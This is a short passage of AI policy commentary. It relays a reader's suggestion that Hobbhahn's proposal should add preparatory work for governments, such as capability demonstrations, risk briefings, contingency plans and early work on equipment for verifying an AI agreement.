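A reader of Hobbhahn's proposal pointed out that because he assumed governments would not act in time, he had left out work that could make them more likely to act or help them act well. The reader suggested demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials, explaining the risks to them and preparing detailed plans for a government that suddenly became concerned.

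Preparation of this kind is worthwhile even for someone who expects institutions to deliver little. It needs few people, does not depend on a treaty, and shortens the delay if political will develops. mRNA researchers did similar preparatory work in the decades before COVID-19. Work on equipment for verifying an AI agreement could start now. Scott Alexander expects it to take a year or two, so if governments waited for a deal in 2029 before starting, the equipment might not be ready before superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project predicts for 2030.
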